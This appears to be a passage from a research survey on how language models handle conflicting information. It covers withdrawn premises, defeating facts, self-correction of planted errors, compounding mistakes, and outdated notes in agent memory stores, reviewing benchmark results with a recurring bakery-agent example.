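Accuracy rose when the model also gave a brief reason, but many errors remained, and the reasons make some of them easier to understand. In one case, candidate S lost priority but still had the top score of 837. Gemma-3-27B stated the rule correctly, then chose X for having "the highest score at 774". It had treated S's loss of priority as removing S from the score comparison too.

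### The same test on logic problems

Park and colleagues adapted three existing benchmarks in the same way. In bAbI, the model uses reports of people's movements to track where they are. If Mary went to the kitchen and then the garden, withdrawing the garden report changes her location to the kitchen, while withdrawing the kitchen report leaves it unchanged. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, the model judges whether a statement follows from facts and rules. In a ProofWriter-style example, Anne is blue and kind, all blue people are quiet, and all kind people are quiet. Withdrawing the fact that Anne is blue doesn't change the conclusion that she is quiet, because she is still kind.

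The averages for the ten models were:

| | Before withdrawal | After: answer should stay | After: answer should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate selection | 100% | 46.7% | 93.1% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% |

On FOLIO, the models scored higher after a premise was withdrawn than before, but only in cases where the withdrawal should have changed the answer. This probably doesn't reflect better reasoning, because the correct new answer in those cases was always "unknown". A model that answered "unknown" after every withdrawal would score 100% on them and 0% on the rest, and Gemma-3-12B came close to that. The withdrawn premise can also be irrelevant to the question. In Park and colleagues' example of a case where the answer should stay the same, the question is whether a cat named Milo is an animal, and the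 withdrawn premise is that Anna is a teacher.

ProofWriter revealed a confusion between withdrawing a statement and denying it. In one example, Qwen3-32B correctly wrote that "the statement cannot be derived" from the remaining evidence, then answered "false" instead of "unknown". The bakery's agent would make the same mistake if it read "Disregard the January note" and told the staff that no van comes on Tuesdays.

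On bAbI, by contrast, the models were slightly less accurate when the answer should change than when it should stay the same. OLMo-2-7B abandoned almost every correct answer in candidate selection but kept most of them on FOLIO. The models therefore don't share a general tendency to change their answers.

Some of the low scores have simpler causes. The models got nearly half of the ProofWriter problems and more than a third of the FOLIO problems wrong before any evidence was withdrawn, and the scores after withdrawal include those problems. The 500 FOLIO test problems also come from only 24 originals, which Park and colleagues varied by renaming people, shuffling premises and negating conclusions. Candidate selection gives the clearest evidence because every model could do the original task.

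### What the models drew on for their second answer

In nine of the models, Park and colleagues also blocked the last token before the new answer from attending to the original evidence, to the model's first answer, or to both, in every layer. Without blocking, these models averaged 51.3% on the selection cases where the answer should stay. Blocking attention to the evidence lowered this by 12.3 points, while blocking attention to the first answer raised it by 0.9.

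Blocking the first answer raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 22 points and lowered Gemma-3-4B's by 18. Such opposite effects largely offset each other in the average, so the small average change does not show that the models used the scores and not their earlier answer. The effects also differed by benchmark. No block moved the FOLIO averages by more than 1.4 points, while on bAbI blocking both sources lowered accuracy by 37 to 39 points.

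Park and colleagues caution against treating these differences as causal. Tokens in between, such as those in the withdrawal message, may already have contained information from the evidence, and the new answer's tokens could still attend to everything. The unblocked runs also used different software and separately generated first answers. The experiment therefore can't establish whether a model recalculated.

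The accuracy figures are better evidence on that question. A model that worked out what the remaining evidence supports should do about equally well whether the answer stays the same or changes, because the calculation is the same. In candidate selection, it only has to compare three numbers. The large accuracy gaps between the two cases suggest that many models reacted to being told that something had changed without working out what followed from the change.

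### When new evidence counts against a conclusion

The opposite error is more common when the model receives a fact that counts against its conclusion but isn't told that anything has been withdrawn. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) gave models general rules about invented things with names like "Kitylu", then added one fact at a time. After each fact, the model was asked whether a certain conclusion held and answered yes, no or unknown. In the tests based on default rules, which hold unless there is an exception, the model also had to state whether the fact strengthened the conclusion, weakened it or had no effect.

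The nine models tested included GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini from OpenAI. When GPT-5.1 had answered "yes" under the default rules and a new fact then defeated that conclusion, it gave the correct new answer only 3.5% of the time. When the new fact supported its "yes", it almost always answered correctly. Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias, after the human tendency to accept evidence that fits existing beliefs.

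GPT-5-mini labelled 95.4% of such defeating facts as weakening the conclusion but correctly revised its answer in only 20.3% of cases. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. The models could state which way the evidence pointed and still give an answer that didn't fit it.

However, the labels may overstate how well the models understood the evidence. The models gave them after the yes-or-no answer, and when Sadhu and colleagues asked some models for the label first, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy in labelling defeating facts fell from 97.0% to 26.4%. The errors also weren't always permanent. When the correct answer changed during a conversation, GPT-5-mini kept its initial answer only about 2% of the time.

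In *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch when documents accumulated over a conversation and some of them were misleading. Of their four main models, Qwen2.5-7B acknowledged contradictory evidence most often (51% of cases) but also made dangerous final recommendations most often (67%). Mistral-7B did both least often (12% and 18%). These percentages are unreliable because a program counted acknowledgements by searching for keywords such as "however", and the small model that graded the recommendations greatly overestimated the danger. Yu and colleagues therefore present the work as a qualitative diagnosis, but human checks also showed that acknowledging a contradiction did not make the advice safer.

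These studies seem to contradict the candidate-selection results, since models keep an answer too long in one and drop it too readily in the other. The form of the message may explain part of the difference, because an instruction to withdraw a named statement clearly signals a change, while a new fact is just another line in the conversation. Presenting the same change to the same models in both forms would test this.

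### Results for newer models

The ten open-weight models in the support-withdrawal study do not represent the strongest models of late 2026 well, because they are much smaller and the main figures come from answers without written reasoning. Even within the study, larger models do better at candidate selection. When the answer should stay, accuracy is 61.7% for Gemma-3-4B, 89.3% for Gemma-3-27B and 97.8% for Qwen3-32B. A frontier model would probably make few mistakes on a task this simple. The FOLIO results are less encouraging, because Qwen3-32B, the best of the ten at candidate selection, kept only 40.8% of the answers it should have kept.

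Sadhu and colleagues' results for GPT-5.1 show that a capable commercial model can fail badly at revision, but they tested it without extended reasoning. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B was 67 points more accurate on facts that supported its answer than on facts that defeated it, and turning reasoning on cut that gap to under one point. Reasoning doesn't guarantee success, though, since GPT-5-mini is a reasoning model and also had a 67-point gap. Its gap disappeared when the problems concerned properties that a class passes down to its members, so the failure depends heavily on the kind of problem.

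ArgGYM, from September 2026, includes more recent models. A program generates a system of facts, rules, exceptions and priorities, and calculates which claims stand. The twelve tasks include predicting which claims change after an update, finding why a claim fails, and adding something that defeats or restores a claim. Deveci and colleagues tested 18 models on 1,440 problems. Gemini 3.8 Flash completely solved 82.4% at high reasoning effort and 61.5% at low effort. No model outside the Gemini family exceeded 45.0%.

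Even Gemini 3.8 Flash had trouble with some of the tasks. When it had to find where the support for a claim broke down and what defeated it, its answers earned 93.6% of the available partial credit, but only 57.5% were completely correct. Its overall success rate fell from 88.1% on the five simplest levels to 76.5% on the five most complex. A nearly correct answer may not be enough for an agent, because one outdated conclusion left in place after an update can send someone to a loading bay on the wrong day.

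ArgGYM is mostly symbolic, and Deveci and colleagues did not test Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. The evidence suggests that newer models, when given time to reason, handle explicit rules and exceptions much better than the small models did, but it doesn't show how often they abandon a conclusion they still have good reason to hold.

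## Contradictions with the model's own earlier output

Everything a model writes becomes part of the context it reads next. If the bakery's agent writes "12 sacks of rye flour left" when the delivery records imply 2, it will read both the records and its own mistake in later steps.

A model processes its own words with the same layers and attention heads it uses for other text. Chat models receive markers that separate their turns from the user's, but training doesn't necessarily teach them that their own turns are less reliable than other text. The text also doesn't record how probable each word was when the model generated it. A "12" that was only slightly more probable than "2" looks the same as a "12" that was almost certain.

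### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether models treat their own mistakes differently from a user's by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks for the answer to 1 + 1, and the model continues a turn that already begins with "The answer is 3." In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies in a new turn.

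A model that corrects the user's 3 but leaves its own evidently knows the right answer. Tsui calls this shortfall the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) ÷ (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

On trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 42.7% when it was in its own turn. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy, was therefore 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57%.

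Across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Tsui used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems in which GPT-4.1 had planted a faulty step, and 448 harder problems with wrong solutions that language models had really produced. The models' average accuracies were:

| | Error in the model's turn | Error in the user's message |
|---|---|---|
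| Trivial questions | 50% | 91% |
| School mathematics | 18% | 88% |
| Harder mathematics | 20% | 62% |

"The answer is 3" conflicts with arithmetic, not with another sentence. In the longer problems, however, a faulty step often conflicts with quantities given in the question. This is an implicit conflict between the question and the model's own text.

Tsui warns that the 64.5% figure applies to planted errors and doesn't estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use. He also took errors that three small models had made and not corrected, and moved them into the user's message. The models reached the right answer in 4.3% to 10.8% of these cases. They may have been unable to correct many of the other errors, since a model that gets a problem wrong unaided often can't solve it. The blind spot may account for more of stronger models' mistakes, but this test didn't include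 them.

### What explains the blind spot

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the example replies that developers use to turn a raw model into an assistant. He counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm". In five widely used collections of ordinary replies, the median reply contained none, and at least 95% of replies contained no more than two. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Some of the difference is because reasoning traces are much longer, but polished replies still give a model few examples of making a mistake and then correcting it.

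To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. On the school problems, its accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in its own turn. Over 98% of the traces were not mathematical, so the model is unlikely to have improved just by learning more mathematics. These results are good evidence that training can reduce the blind spot, but weaker evidence that a lack of corrections caused it, because a model trained on the traces also learns to write at length before it settles on an answer.

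In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) give more weight to how the text is labeled. They planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in an agent's earlier reasoning and asked the agent to check its work. In other versions, they also repeated the claim word for word in a user's message, a tool result or a block marked as memory. When the claim appeared only in its own reasoning, Llama-3.3-70B never explicitly rejected it. It did so in 60% of cases when a user's message repeated the claim, 87% when a memory block did and 3% when a tool result did. Claude Sonnet 4 explicitly rejected the claim in 53% of cases when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, and in 93% when either a user's message or a memory block repeated it. Each figure is based on 30 problems.

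However, the versions with a new label also contain a second copy of the claim, close to the request to check. A model might reject the claim more often because the extra copy draws attention to it. Chen and colleagues examined this in Qwen2.5-72B by marking the second copy with brackets or tags that didn't assign it to a speaker. They attribute part of the improvement to this separation and the rest to the role label. Their measure counts only explicit rejections, so it misses another form of silent resolution, in which agents often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim.

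Tsui's experiment has a similar ambiguity. The model has to reply to a user's message, and so address the sum again, whereas its own turn can end after "The answer is 3." Tsui acknowledges that his design can't separate the effect of the speaker from that of the position in the conversation. He also shifted Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states towards those it computes when the user makes the error, which raised its accuracy on the school problems from 1.9% to as much as 31.4% without any change to the text. But he derived the shift by comparing the same two versions, so this result has the same ambiguity.

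The two explanations are compatible, because a role label affects a model's behaviour only if training has given it that effect. Both imply that the models could correct many of the planted errors, as does Tsui's finding that adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the blind spot. If the role label is part of the cause, reviewing the work in a fresh session, as *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes, should help.

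A third explanation is that some errors are harder to correct than others. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that weaker models corrected their own mistakes 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model did, and suggests that stronger models make "deeper" errors. This may explain why some natural errors survive, because a model that has solved the easy parts of a problem correctly has only difficult mistakes left to find. It can't explain the gap for planted errors, since each model saw the same errors in both places.

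### Errors that make later errors more likely

A mistake that stays in the context can also affect later work. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this with a running sum in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to the total. If the first two words are "apple" (12) and "chair" (−5), the correct totals are 12 and then 7.

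The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. For example, if the model writes 9 instead of 7 and the next word is worth 10, an answer of 19 counts as correct. An early mistake therefore doesn't automatically make every later turn wrong.

If accuracy stayed at 99% per turn, a model would have a 50% chance of completing about 69 turns without a mistake. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained an error. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Either the longer context or the accumulating mistakes in it could have caused this decline.

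To separate the effect of the history's length from the effect of errors in it, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The history was equally long in every version. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start because of the length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors increased, an additional effect they call self-conditioning.

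Larger models mostly overcame the effect of length but not self-conditioning. With an error-free history, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100, but their accuracy still fell as the researchers added errors to the history. Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on did not show self-conditioning.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same tendency that lets a model learn from examples in its prompt. After a long list of wrong totals, another wrong total is a fairly likely continuation. Each error in the history conflicts with the dictionary and the previous total, so the model has the information to identify it. Its later answers still get worse, which suggests that it partly follows the errors as examples.

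### Carrying a wrong number forward

An agent can also do each new step correctly and still be wrong because it started from a wrong number. If the bakery's agent records 12 sacks of flour when there are 2, then correctly subtracts one sack a day, its count will stay 10 too high. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of how agents fail, describes such errors persisting in tables, plans and partial edits that later steps reuse as if they were correct.

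In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, process a ledger one record at a time for 400 steps. For each record, the model wrote how many records it had processed so far, copied a code in capital letters and added two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead of the sum. Serval scored the count, the code and sum, and the recognition of duplicates separately.

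In 20 unaltered runs, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed the count in one of the model's own lines, around step 100, to a number 10 too high. For example, a line that should have read 101 would read 111, directly below a line reading 100. The count should rise by one each time, so the conflict is explicit, but in all 20 runs the model's count was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later.

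Continuing from the previous line isn't unreasonable, and Serval notes that the task asked the model to carry the count forward. The model could have been applying a "previous number plus one" rule without checking the earlier lines, which would explain both its perfect count in normal runs and its failure to correct the planted error.

When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, even without a planted error. In one set of runs, 5,072 of the 8,000 lines had a wrong count. The error rate for codes and sums was 0.58%, compared with 0.77% without the irrelevant text. A single accuracy score for whole lines would make the model look barely able to do the task, although it processed nearly every record correctly and was mostly repeating an earlier mistake in the count.

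These results also suggest a limit to self-conditioning. Most lines in the history contained an error, but the model did not become noticeably worse at the sums. Serval's data can't rule out a modest increase in wrong sums. Errors in one part of a task may therefore make similar errors more likely without affecting the rest.

In a further test, Serval stated the correct count once, just after the model's first counting error. In 5 of the 15 runs available for analysis, the count never became correct again. The model continued from its own wrong number, even though the newest message contained the correct count.

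### Wrong turns in conversation

In a conversation, the equivalent of a wrong count is a misunderstanding of what the user wants. Suppose the baker asks the agent to order flour for the week, and the agent drafts an order for wheat flour. The baker then adds that the order is for the rye loaves. The agent now has the information it needs to correct the draft, but its own order for wheat is still in the context. Serval cites a 2025 study by Laban and colleagues for the finding that models do not recover after taking a wrong turn in a conversation.

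*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) expresses the problem as an inequality. When a user reveals a task a little at a time, the model is less likely, on average, to answer correctly if it reads its own earlier replies along with the user's messages than if it reads the user's messages alone. This is striking because the replies only add text, so an ideal reasoner could ignore them and do no worse.

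The paper attributes the lost accuracy to outdated interpretations in the model's earlier replies, and cites an experiment in which leaving those replies out recovered much of it. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) similarly reports that reasoning errors and hallucinations can spread from one reply to the next in real conversations. But some follow-up requests depend on an earlier reply, so a system can't always discard earlier replies.

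### Contradictions that models write themselves

In an early study from 2023, Mündler and colleagues measured contradictions that models produced themselves, rather than planted errors. They had four models write short encyclopaedia-style descriptions of 30 subjects. For each sentence, they gave the model the text before it and asked it to state the same kind of fact again. In one case, ChatGPT first described the PlayStation 4 as the eighth generation of PlayStation consoles, then called it the fourth when asked again. They found contradictions for 15.7% of GPT-4's sentences, the lowest rate among the four models, and 22.9% of Vicuna-13B's, the highest.

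These rates don't measure how often the descriptions contradicted themselves, because the second sentence in each pair was never part of them. The method mainly shows where a model's knowledge is unstable. In 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictions, both sentences were wrong, so choosing either one would still have left a false statement.

*Lost in Stories*, from March 2026, looks for contradictions within a single text. Its benchmark, ConStory-Bench, has 2,000 prompts that ask for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. It tests whether a model avoids creating contradictions, while the plot-hole tests check whether it can find them. In one example, a patient is named Michael Johnson in a hospital file but Robert Wilson on his identification card.

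GPT-5 with reasoning had the lowest rate, with 0.113 errors per 10,000 words, or about one error every 88,000 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.305, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.520 and MiniMax-M1 had 3.447. Length complicates the comparison, because GPT-5's stories averaged 9,050 words and MiniMax-M1's averaged only 1,442. For most models, the most common errors involved factual details or the order and timing of events.

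The true rates are probably higher than the reported ones. In a test with 1,000 planted errors, the automated checker found 55.0% of them, and 88.4% of its reports were correct. If it performs equally well on natural errors, the true rates are about 1.6 times the reported ones. The checker runs on o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and may miss some of the same errors as GPT-5.

For each contradiction, the researchers recorded where the story first stated the fact and where it contradicted it, as a percentage of the story's length:

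| | Fact stated | Contradicted | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and times | 23% | 49% | 30% |
| Geography | 20% | 39% | 31% |
| Quantities | 23% | 41% | 24% |
| Rules of the story's world | 24% | 39% | 23% |
| What characters remember | 22% | 38% | 25% |
| Names | 22% | 34% | 23% |

In a 9,000-word story, a gap of 30% is about 2,700 words, well within these models' context windows, so the earlier fact was still available when the model contradicted it. For slips in narrative perspective, the average gap was only 4.7%, so they probably have a different cause.

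The positions of these contradictions are surprising, because a story has more facts to contradict as it goes on. If the risk rose in proportion to the amount of text already written, the average contradiction would come two-thirds of the way through, but all six averages fall before the halfway point. The number of errors also grew roughly in line with story length, whereas strong self-conditioning should make it grow faster. Self-conditioning may affect stories less than running sums, perhaps because one wrong name doesn't establish a pattern of wrong names. But the checker could also be missing more of the later contradictions, which would produce the same result.

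Two Qwen3 models were also less certain of the next word in passages containing errors, where their average uncertainty, measured as entropy, was 12% and 19% higher than in the text as a whole. *Lost in Stories* concludes that the model "does not err unknowingly", but the evidence doesn't establish this, because names, dates and numbers are often hard to predict even when they are consistent with the story. A better test would compare the contradictory passages with consistent ones that contain the same kinds of detail.

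## Contradictions between new evidence and stored notes

An agent with a memory store can also miss a contradiction because it reads back only some of its notes, so one of the two conflicting statements may never reach the model. Even when both do, models often follow the older one.

### How a memory store works

*Mental Model Management* (Kramer, 2026) breaks the work of a memory store into small operations. The system extracts the facts worth keeping from a conversation and writes each as a short note. It then looks up existing notes on the subject to decide whether to add a new note or rewrite an old one. Later, when someone asks a question, the system retrieves the best-matching notes and puts them in the model's context along with the question. The model receives only those notes, which may be five or twenty out of thousands.

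At the bakery, the agent would extract "Supplier delivers on Tuesdays" from a long January email and drop the rest. When an email in June gives Friday as the delivery day, the agent should rewrite that note. If it adds a second note instead, the store contains both days, and the agent may retrieve either note or both the next time someone asks about deliveries.

Retrieval usually depends on embeddings. An encoder, a language model trained for the purpose, turns each note into a list of numbers in such a way that texts about similar things get similar lists. It does the same with the question. The system then ranks the notes by the cosine of the angle between the question's list *q* and each note's list *d*:

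similarity(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. An older method, BM25, ranks notes by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight.

Neither method measures whether a note is still true. The question "When does the supplier deliver?" doesn't mention a day, so it resembles the Tuesday and Friday notes about equally. *TEMPS* (2026) points out that common encoders are not trained to distinguish between times, and *CoDeR* (2026) reports that similarity search can fail when the meaning depends on a negation. A question about Tuesday deliveries therefore closely matches both a note that they have stopped and the note it cancels.

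### How often the search returns an outdated note

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how often retrieval ranks an outdated note first, using 892 Wikidata facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as the cyclist Peter Sagan's team. The store contains "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and, from a later year, "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies". A question about his current team includes his name but neither team's, so both notes match it about equally well. On the 468 test facts, similarity search ranked an outdated version first 53.0% of the time, and BM25 59.2%. Since each fact had just over two versions on average, similarity search did about as well as picking a version at random.

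Sorting the two best matches by date put the current version first for 92.5% of the questions. But the old version usually stayed in the context, which lowered the accuracy of one of the two models answering from the notes, Qwen2.5-14B, from 55.8% to 32.9%. The other, GLM-4.6, improved from 61.1% to 67.7%. When Murshed gave Qwen the same notes in reverse order, sorting by date improved its accuracy by 13.9 points, so the order of the notes influenced its choice.

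A more controlled comparison used two search methods that ranked the same note first for every question and differed only in whether older versions of the fact could appear among the other four notes. Allowing older versions lowered Qwen's accuracy from 98.3% to 32.7% and GLM's from 97.9% to 68.4%. When each note showed its year, however, Qwen scored 98.3% with either method.

If the stored notes have no dates, a model can't tell which of Sagan's teams is current, so much of the fault lies in how the store presents the notes. The model could still say that the notes disagree. If it names one team without mentioning the other, it has resolved the contradiction silently, even if it guessed right.

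Some memory systems detect an update and then fail to use it. Graphiti, which stores facts as links in a graph, correctly marked the old fact as invalid in 157 of 179 updates, but its default search does not use these marks and ranked the current value first for only 34.7% of questions. After Murshed changed the search to put valid facts first, this rose to 83.3%. A recent release of another system, Mem0, does not compare incoming notes with stored ones, although an earlier release did.

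### An old fact beside its correction

Murshed's undated notes gave the model no indication of which version to prefer. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, used a benchmark of numbered statements in which each conflict is explicit. The prompt included the rule that a higher-numbered statement replaces any lower-numbered one that conflicts with it.

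The first experiment varied how much text the search could return from a history of 455 statements. At every limit, the context included the newest version of the relevant fact for all 100 questions. Yet Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 45% with a limit of 64 tokens to 32% with a limit of 512. On the 74 questions with a conflicting older statement, accuracy fell from 25.7% to 12.2%.

To separate the effect of the old fact from that of extra text, Poikarayil and colleagues then gave the model four statements for each of these 74 questions. In one version, the context held the newest fact and three unrelated statements. In the other, the old fact replaced one of the unrelated statements. Qwen2.5-7B answered every question correctly without the old fact but only 33 (44.6%) with it. Qwen3-14B's accuracy dropped from 100% to 87.8%. In every new error, the model gave the outdated answer.

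These models' inputs were too short for length to explain the errors. Prior knowledge might explain them, because the benchmark's updates are invented and often false. In one history, a true statement that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro* is followed by a false one that Thomas Kyd did. A model that answers "Beaumarchais" may be relying on what it learned in training, with the old statement as a reminder. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using unfamiliar names or reversing the order of the statements. Murshed's results make it less likely that prior knowledge is the whole explanation, because changing only the order of the notes changed Qwen's accuracy.

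### STALE: updates that do not mention the old belief

People seldom number their statements or say which ones they are replacing. Chao and colleagues built *STALE* around implicit conflicts, in which a new message and world knowledge together imply that an old belief no longer holds, though no message explicitly retracts it.

In the benchmark's main example, a user enjoys cycling to work every day and asks for advice on gear. Months later, the user has broken a leg playing basketball and asks how to recover. People don't cycle to work with a broken leg, but the new message doesn't mention cycling. This is a knock-on conflict, the harder of the benchmark's two kinds, because a change in health invalidates a belief about the commute. A question about renewing a monthly train pass would have created a same-attribute conflict instead, because it concerns the commute directly.

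In this example, the benchmark's direct question is whether the user still cycles to work. The loaded question is worded as if the user does, for example as a request for a scenic cycling route to the office tomorrow. The practical question is how best to get to a meeting at the office, with no mention of the bike or the leg.

There are 400 conflicts, half of each kind, and 1,200 questions. Language models wrote the conflicting messages, and people reviewed and edited them. Each pair is part of a history of 50 conversations totalling about 152,000 tokens, and the other conversations are about unrelated topics.

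"Implies" is too strong for some of these cases. In one, a user who is used to the pace of life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion that dry heat has driven indoors and into a boot. The user has probably moved, but could be on holiday. The grading of the direct question allows for this, because the model passes if it recognises that the old belief may no longer hold.

### Results on STALE

The main test gave each model the whole history, or as much as fitted with both key conversations kept in. LightMem is a memory system that uses GPT-4o-mini to write notes and answer from them. The success rates were:

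| | Same attribute: direct | Same attribute: loaded | Same attribute: practical | Knock-on: direct | Knock-on: loaded | Knock-on: practical | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 30% | 71% | 69% | 14% | 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% | 4% | 39% | 42% | 3.5% | 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% | 2% | 29% | 9% | 2% | 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 0% | 11% | 9.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 8.7% |
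| LightMem | 52.5% | 1% | 23.5% | 21.5% | 0.5% | 7.5% | 17.8% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested, recognised 92% of the outdated same-attribute beliefs when asked about them directly, but objected in only 30% of cases when a question was based on the old belief. It could evidently work out that the belief was outdated, but unless asked, it usually either didn't do so or didn't say so. Models show a similar gap in mathematics problems, where they detect flawed premises more often when prompted to look for them.

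A loaded question is also new evidence. If a stored note says the user has injured a leg, and somebody writes in June that the user cycles every day, a model could reasonably conclude that the leg has healed. But it has no good reason to suggest a route without mentioning the injury, and any mention of the user's new situation would have been enough to pass.

Knock-on conflicts were harder for every model in the table. Gemini's success rate fell by 23 points on direct questions and by 16 points on each of the other two kinds. GPT-5.4 had the most trouble with direct questions about knock-on conflicts, recognising only 9% of the outdated beliefs, but it gave suitable practical advice in 17% of cases. A model can therefore act on new information without being able to report that an old belief is outdated, perhaps because the new message alone is enough to answer the practical question.

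Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, ran the benchmark with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, which answered from retrieved passages rather than the whole history. According to the benchmark's original judge, the model succeeded on 60.5% of direct questions, 21.0% of loaded ones and 59.5% of practical ones for same-attribute conflicts. For knock-on conflicts, the figures were 29.5%, 13.0% and 41.5%.

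The search found both the old belief and the new evidence in only 58% of scenarios, so these scores don't show that Claude Sonnet 5 is worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro at noticing conflicts. Sun and He explain that the new evidence is often a remark about a life event that shares no words with the question or the old belief. For example, a search for "commute" is unlikely to return a message about basketball.

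### Where the new evidence loses its effect

To find out why models fail even with the full history, Chao and colleagues measured attention in Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B. For each layer, they calculated the average share of attention from the tokens in one passage to a target passage. For comparison, they calculated the share to the unrelated conversation next to each target.

The question's tokens attended to both the old and the new conversation clearly more than to neighbouring conversations. The new conversation's tokens attended to the old one only weakly, about as much as to an unrelated conversation. The models seem to have connected the broken leg with the bike only when a question called for one of them, not while reading about the leg. When they answered practical questions wrongly, they also tended to attend relatively less to the new conversation, especially in the middle layers.

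Because of the causal mask, the model can make this connection only at the later message or at the question. A loaded question about cycling directs attention to the old conversation, but nothing in the question points to an injury.

The measurements can't establish that weak attention caused the errors. Attention weights don't fully determine what a model outputs, and information can also travel through intermediate tokens. The averages could also hide a real comparison. In a 1,000-token conversation, if one of a layer's 20 heads directs all of one token's attention to the old conversation, that adds only 1/20,000 to the average. Each group contained at most 20 examples, and the correct answers to loaded questions were too few to analyse. Chao and colleagues describe the analysis as diagnostic and make no causal claim.

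The other diagnosis concerns LightMem, whose notes could be traced from storage to answer. When new evidence arrived, LightMem retrieved the three most similar notes, which included the relevant old note in 60.5% of cases. It marked only 3.3% of those old notes for an update. As a result, it revised the old note in about 2% of all cases, and in the rest both the old and new notes stayed in the store.

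Retrieval often returned both the old note and the new evidence. For direct questions, the 20 retrieved notes included the new evidence 77.5% of the time, but an old note ranked first 88.2% of the time. Even when the new evidence was retrieved, LightMem failed on 56.1% of direct questions, 99.0% of loaded questions and 78.6% of practical questions.

In one case, a user who had lived in Seattle later set up utilities at a new place in Austin. LightMem answered correctly when asked directly whether the user had moved, but when asked for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, it supplied them. It had ranked the old Seattle note first and the most relevant Austin note tenth. In another case, a user who once sealed windows against damp coastal air later described sweeping red grit off stucco and checking the watering of agave plants, which suggest a dry climate. LightMem retrieved both the old and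 new notes but still recommended sealing the windows.

GPT-4o-mini is a weak model by the standards of late 2026, and it did even worse when it had the two conversations in its context and no memory store. Some of these failures therefore come from the model rather than the store. But CUPMEM, a prototype that checks old notes when new evidence arrives, raised the same model's overall score to 68.0%, so handling notes better can make up for much of the model's weakness.

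### Model size and misleading dates

On *STALE*, the larger Qwen3.5 model did better than the 9-billion-parameter one, which scored 14.6% overall. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, examined the effect of size more closely in four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In one of their tasks, an agent has to book a room. An old note says Room A, but the correct answer is Room B. In some versions, the prompt also includes an entry from an authoritative calendar that gives Room B. The models chose the outdated value this often:

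| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old note only | 92% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Old and current notes, no calendar | 50% | 50% | 1% | 0% |
| Calendar and a plain old note | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Calendar and an old note made to look current | 63% | 72% | 93% | 100% |

Hu and Ramachandran take the top row as evidence that models of every size trust stored notes too much. This reading is harsh, because the model has to pick one of three options and the note is its only evidence, so Room A is the sensible answer. The two middle rows are better evidence of how models handle conflicts, and there the larger models almost always chose correctly.

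In the bottom row, the larger models did worse than the smaller ones, which reverses the usual pattern. Further tests varied the note's date, label, source and position separately. Giving the old note a later date than the calendar entry made the two larger models 52 and 56 points more likely to follow the note, compared with 26 and 15 points for the smaller ones. A date one day later was enough. The larger models read dates more accurately, which may be why a false date misled them more. An official-sounding source had a smaller effect, of 11 to 14 points at every size.

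This seems to disagree with *STALE*, where larger models resist old beliefs better, but the later message is always correct in *STALE*, while the false note in the room-booking test has the latest date. A model that simply trusts the latest statement would do well on same-attribute conflicts in *STALE* and fail with the misdated note. This habit would help less with knock-on conflicts, because the model would still have to work out that a broken leg affects the commute.

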